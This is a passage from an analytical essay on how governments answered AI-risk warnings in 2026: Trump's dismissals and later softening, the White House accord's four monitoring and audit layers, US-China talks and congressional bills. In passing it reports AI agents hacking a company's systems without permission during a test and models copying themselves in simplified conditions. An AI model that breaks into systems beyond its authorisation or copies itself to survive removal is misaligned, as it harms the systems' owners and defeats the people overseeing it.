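The Institute's figures on self-copying show a trend across models, which partly fills the gap that made the GPT-4 test of 2023 so hard to interpret. But the tests took place in simplified conditions, so a 60% success rate does not mean that a model could survive on the internet while people were trying to remove it.

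Testing may have become less reliable. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser, of a research institute, saying that as models grow more powerful "it's harder to conduct oversight of them". She added that it was getting harder to understand why they act as they do. Her institute supports compulsory audits, which gives it an interest in the question, but Bengio's writers had reached a similar conclusion about tests. Governments in 2026 knew much more about what models could do, but they also had new reasons to doubt a reassuring test result.

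### Trump's replies to the warnings

In September 2026 several company heads asked for something close to what they had refused in 2023. Amodei led a call to "pace the frontier", which Altman and Elon Musk joined, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. Altman had rejected the pause letter's reasons three years earlier. AP pointed out that it was less clear how much supervision the companies would accept in practice.

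Trump first answered that the country already had what it needed, a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). That month he also phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. He told Huang over the loudspeaker that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", Financial Express reported. He suggested that critics of AI were helping political opponents or China.

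Jean-Pierre had laughed at a question about extinction in 2023 but then said the administration took AI very seriously. Biden had said it remained to be seen whether AI was dangerous. Trump flatly denied the danger of a takeover, two months after AI agents had broken into a company's systems. He questioned the motives of the people giving the warning, several of whom ran companies that would have to slow down, when he could have argued that the incidents were minor and that people had stopped them.

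On 29 September he and six company heads signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, including systems far less able than people, so the accord's title does not show that Trump had accepted the warnings about superhuman machines. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts describe four layers of control:

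- Each company monitors its models during training and use, for instance for risks involving cyberattacks or biological weapons, and prevents them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and repairs any faults.
- An outside auditor checks the same things independently.
- An independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits and makes sure that the company acts on them.

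One important improvement on the voluntary commitments of July 2023 is that the accord's controls also apply during training. The earlier commitments promised a full range of tests only for major public releases. A promise limited in that way would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. The accord's explicit mention of hacking is almost certainly a response to the incidents.

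The accord has familiar weaknesses. No official can compel a company to comply with it, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies also hire their own auditors. This only partly answers Sunak's 2023 objection that developers should not be "marking their own homework", because the auditors depend on the companies for their fees. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 commitments, were not among the six.

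Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vance defended working with AI companies instead of regulating them. This was essentially his position in Paris in February 2025, although the evidence had changed a good deal in the nineteen months since.

The administration did give the accord some dates. According to a White House statement summarised in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim to" have their board committees meet by the same day. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but the audit's value will depend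 on the standards, which may not exist until a month after the auditors start work.

Other parts of the government relied on existing law. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, opened an investigation into several AI companies. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, promised to enforce the law strictly but warned that companies might use safety concerns to win rules that shut out competitors, according to Baker Botts. He is a vice chair of the new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that will consider whether liability law can hold AI companies to account. Trump gave the group 120 days in October to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027.

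Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, as Josh Hawley argued at the Senate hearing in May 2023. It is a sensible response to a break-in, where the victim can sue and the court can order the company to pay, but it offers much less protection against extinction because no court would remain to enforce it.

### "I don't mind guardrails"

On 8 November, five days after his party lost both houses of Congress, Trump told CBS's *60 Minutes* that AI's risks could be managed and that he would work with Democrats on safeguards. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, but he would not accept rules that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*).

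The interviewer, Ross Douthat, pressed Trump harder than Peter Doocy had pressed Jean-Pierre in 2023. He told him that people in the industry spoke of a 10% chance that the technology would destroy humanity. According to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, Trump answered that China would have the technology anyway, that the risk was less real than people claimed, and that the Justice Department could manage it.

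Most leaders in 2023 had avoided saying how large they thought the danger was, but Trump said he thought the 10% figure was too high. He didn't say what figure he would accept, or how prosecutors would manage a system that had escaped human control. His point about China is more serious, since an American halt could leave a less careful developer in the lead. But that is an argument about whether a halt would work, which would apply equally if the chance of disaster were 10% or 0.1%, and it is also a reason to seek an agreement with China.

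Trump also said that China had "no guardrails", but China has required public generative AI services to pass security assessments since August 2023. Its rules deal largely with political content and social stability, so they would not necessarily catch a model that could copy itself. Still, Chinese developers face more binding rules than Trump implied.

Between September and November, Trump went from calling the fear of an AI takeover a hoax to calling the risks manageable. The election explains the change better than any new finding about AI in those weeks.

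### Talks with China and at the UN

Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in late September to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the two governments' official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments described the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits.

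Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would partly fill a gap left by Bletchley, where China signed the declaration but took no part in the agreement on testing. Testing methods are also a good starting point for rivals because one side can share a test without revealing how its own models work, although some tests for dangerous abilities would still be too sensitive to share.

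Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before they met, Trump told other Pacific leaders that AI was something "we have to watch" and that it had "some bad elements", but then said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", Daily Sabah reported. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, had told the same gathering that the lack of global governance posed an "enormous risk". Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that Xi called for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

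Xi's words were close to what his ambassador had told the Security Council in July 2023. China also still had an interest in cooperation that had little to do with safety. Three days before the meeting, the United States had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Trump could oppose a global regulator and still agree to a warning channel because the channel does not limit what American companies build.

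The US and China promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In November 2024, Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Involvement is a weaker condition than control, because a person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved in the decision without really controlling it.

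The channel may turn out to be the most useful result. If an AI agent attacked a Chinese network from an American data centre, it could look as if the United States had ordered the attack. In July OpenAI itself needed a week to establish what its agents had done, so two rival governments would have good reason to talk before responding. Neither government explained in the September texts what counts as an incident or how quickly one side must report it.

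Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, the Associated Press reported. In 2023 the Council had heard from Jack Clark of Anthropic, who did not mention extinction. Now the companies sent their chief executives to talk about the danger, and the Council's members had real incidents to ask about. The Council still had no power to inspect a model, and the United States, a permanent member, could veto any resolution granting that power.

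### Bills in Congress and a missing bill in London

Several senators who had questioned Altman and the other witnesses in 2023 were now proposing laws. John Kennedy, who had told the witnesses to assume that AI might "kill all of us", planned a bill on an AI kill switch, and Hawley had his own safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in mid-September that neither bill had a timetable for a vote. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the chance to act before the elections as essentially gone.

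Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further. Their plan to ban superintelligence, covered in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Like the pause letter, it includes a pause. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* sets out the main terms. The House bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the new department's secretary would adjust every year. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

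The bill defines "more powerful than GPT-4", which the pause letter's signatories had never done. Its pause has no six-month limit and would last until Congress had funded the department and officials had written the rules. The bill uses the EU's threshold, which more than 30 models had already passed by mid-2025. Depending on its exceptions, a ban on modifying these models might stop a developer from retraining one to correct a dangerous fault.

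The permanent ban would be harder to apply. It covers AI that surpasses people in most fields or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. An inspector would have to decide whether a model fit that description, and the international reports' own experts could not agree on how to tell.

Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike for their use of power and water, and voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. The poll is therefore weak evidence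 of how many voters feared extinction.

The narrower proposals have better prospects. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more reporting of safety incidents and to add audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety that will also look into the causes of future incidents. Sceptics and worried members could both support these measures because each measure would produce evidence. Chuck Schumer, who ran the closed forums of 2023 and still leads the Senate Democrats, had not said whether he wanted a joint committee on AI.

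Even so, Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in each house. If all 435 representatives and 100 senators voted, the Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. Most bills also need 60 votes to reach a final vote in the Senate, so the Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to get those bills to Trump.

American states had already passed laws on frontier models, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Lautier concluded that Trump objects to any guardrail once someone has written it. The Standard notes that his 2026 order on frontier models also rules out compulsory licences before release. He could agree to a deal on reporting and audits without abandoning that position, but not to one on licences.

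Britain had also not legislated. On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A week earlier the government had published an update on its AI policy that listed no bill for frontier models. The Commons science committee had asked for a "tightly-focussed" bill in August 2023, so committees had urged two governments of different parties to legislate. Sunak had said that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. His successors could less easily make that argument, because they had come to office promising to legislate and the Institute he founded had spent three years testing models.

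### Old replies and new ones

Most of the replies in 2026 resembled those of 2023. The Federal Trade Commission, and Trump in his reference to the Justice Department, cited what the government already had, as Jean-Pierre had done. Carney endorsed the concern and asked for international rules, as von der Leyen and Guterres had. By November, Trump had accepted the concern but rejected a halt, as the MEPs had in April 2023, although he accepted much less of the concern than they did.

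A head of government denied the warnings outright, and elected members of a national legislature proposed a detailed bill to stop advanced AI development, with prison terms. Both kinds of reply were new. In 2023 the American politicians who replied had mostly taken positions between these two. The evidence improved in the meantime, but it did not bring politicians closer to agreement.

One reason is that the same incident can support either side. People who feared loss of control could point out that AI agents had attacked a company without permission and that their developer took a week to notice, while skeptics could answer that people found and contained the agents. The incidents were good evidence about the models of 2026, but the disagreement was mainly about later, more capable ones.

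Another explanation is that politicians had tied AI safety to other disputes, which better evidence about AI could not settle. By 2026 a position on AI safety was also partly a position on China, data centres, the power of technology companies and Trump himself.

### What the leaders of 2023 said and did later

In November 2023, Kamala Harris told the London audience that people already harmed by algorithms faced something "existential". When she accepted the Democratic nomination for president in August 2024, she promised that the United States would lead the world in AI and that "America, not China" would win the competition for the century. Trump was not alone in emphasizing winning, though candidates rarely express doubts about a technology in a convention speech.

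In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden called AI the most consequential technology of our time, "perhaps of all time", and warned of threats to rights, privacy, work and national security. He still did not mention extinction. Five days later, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

Von der Leyen said in May 2025 that she had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. Researchers asked the Commission for the evidence behind this, and the documents it released pointed to public statements by Amodei, Altman and Huang. She had also relied on the standing of AI's developers in September 2023, when she read the extinction statement aloud. By May 2025 the Commission had helped nominate advisers to Bengio's report, which had set out the disagreement about timing, so she had a better source available than the company heads.

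In October 2025, Sunak became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, which had both taken part in the Bletchley summit. He said he would give the fees to a charity he and his wife had founded. The committee that vets jobs for former ministers barred him from lobbying the British government for the companies until two years after he left office. The appointments do not show what influenced him in 2023, but he now defends his decision not to legislate while advising two of the firms that a law would have covered.
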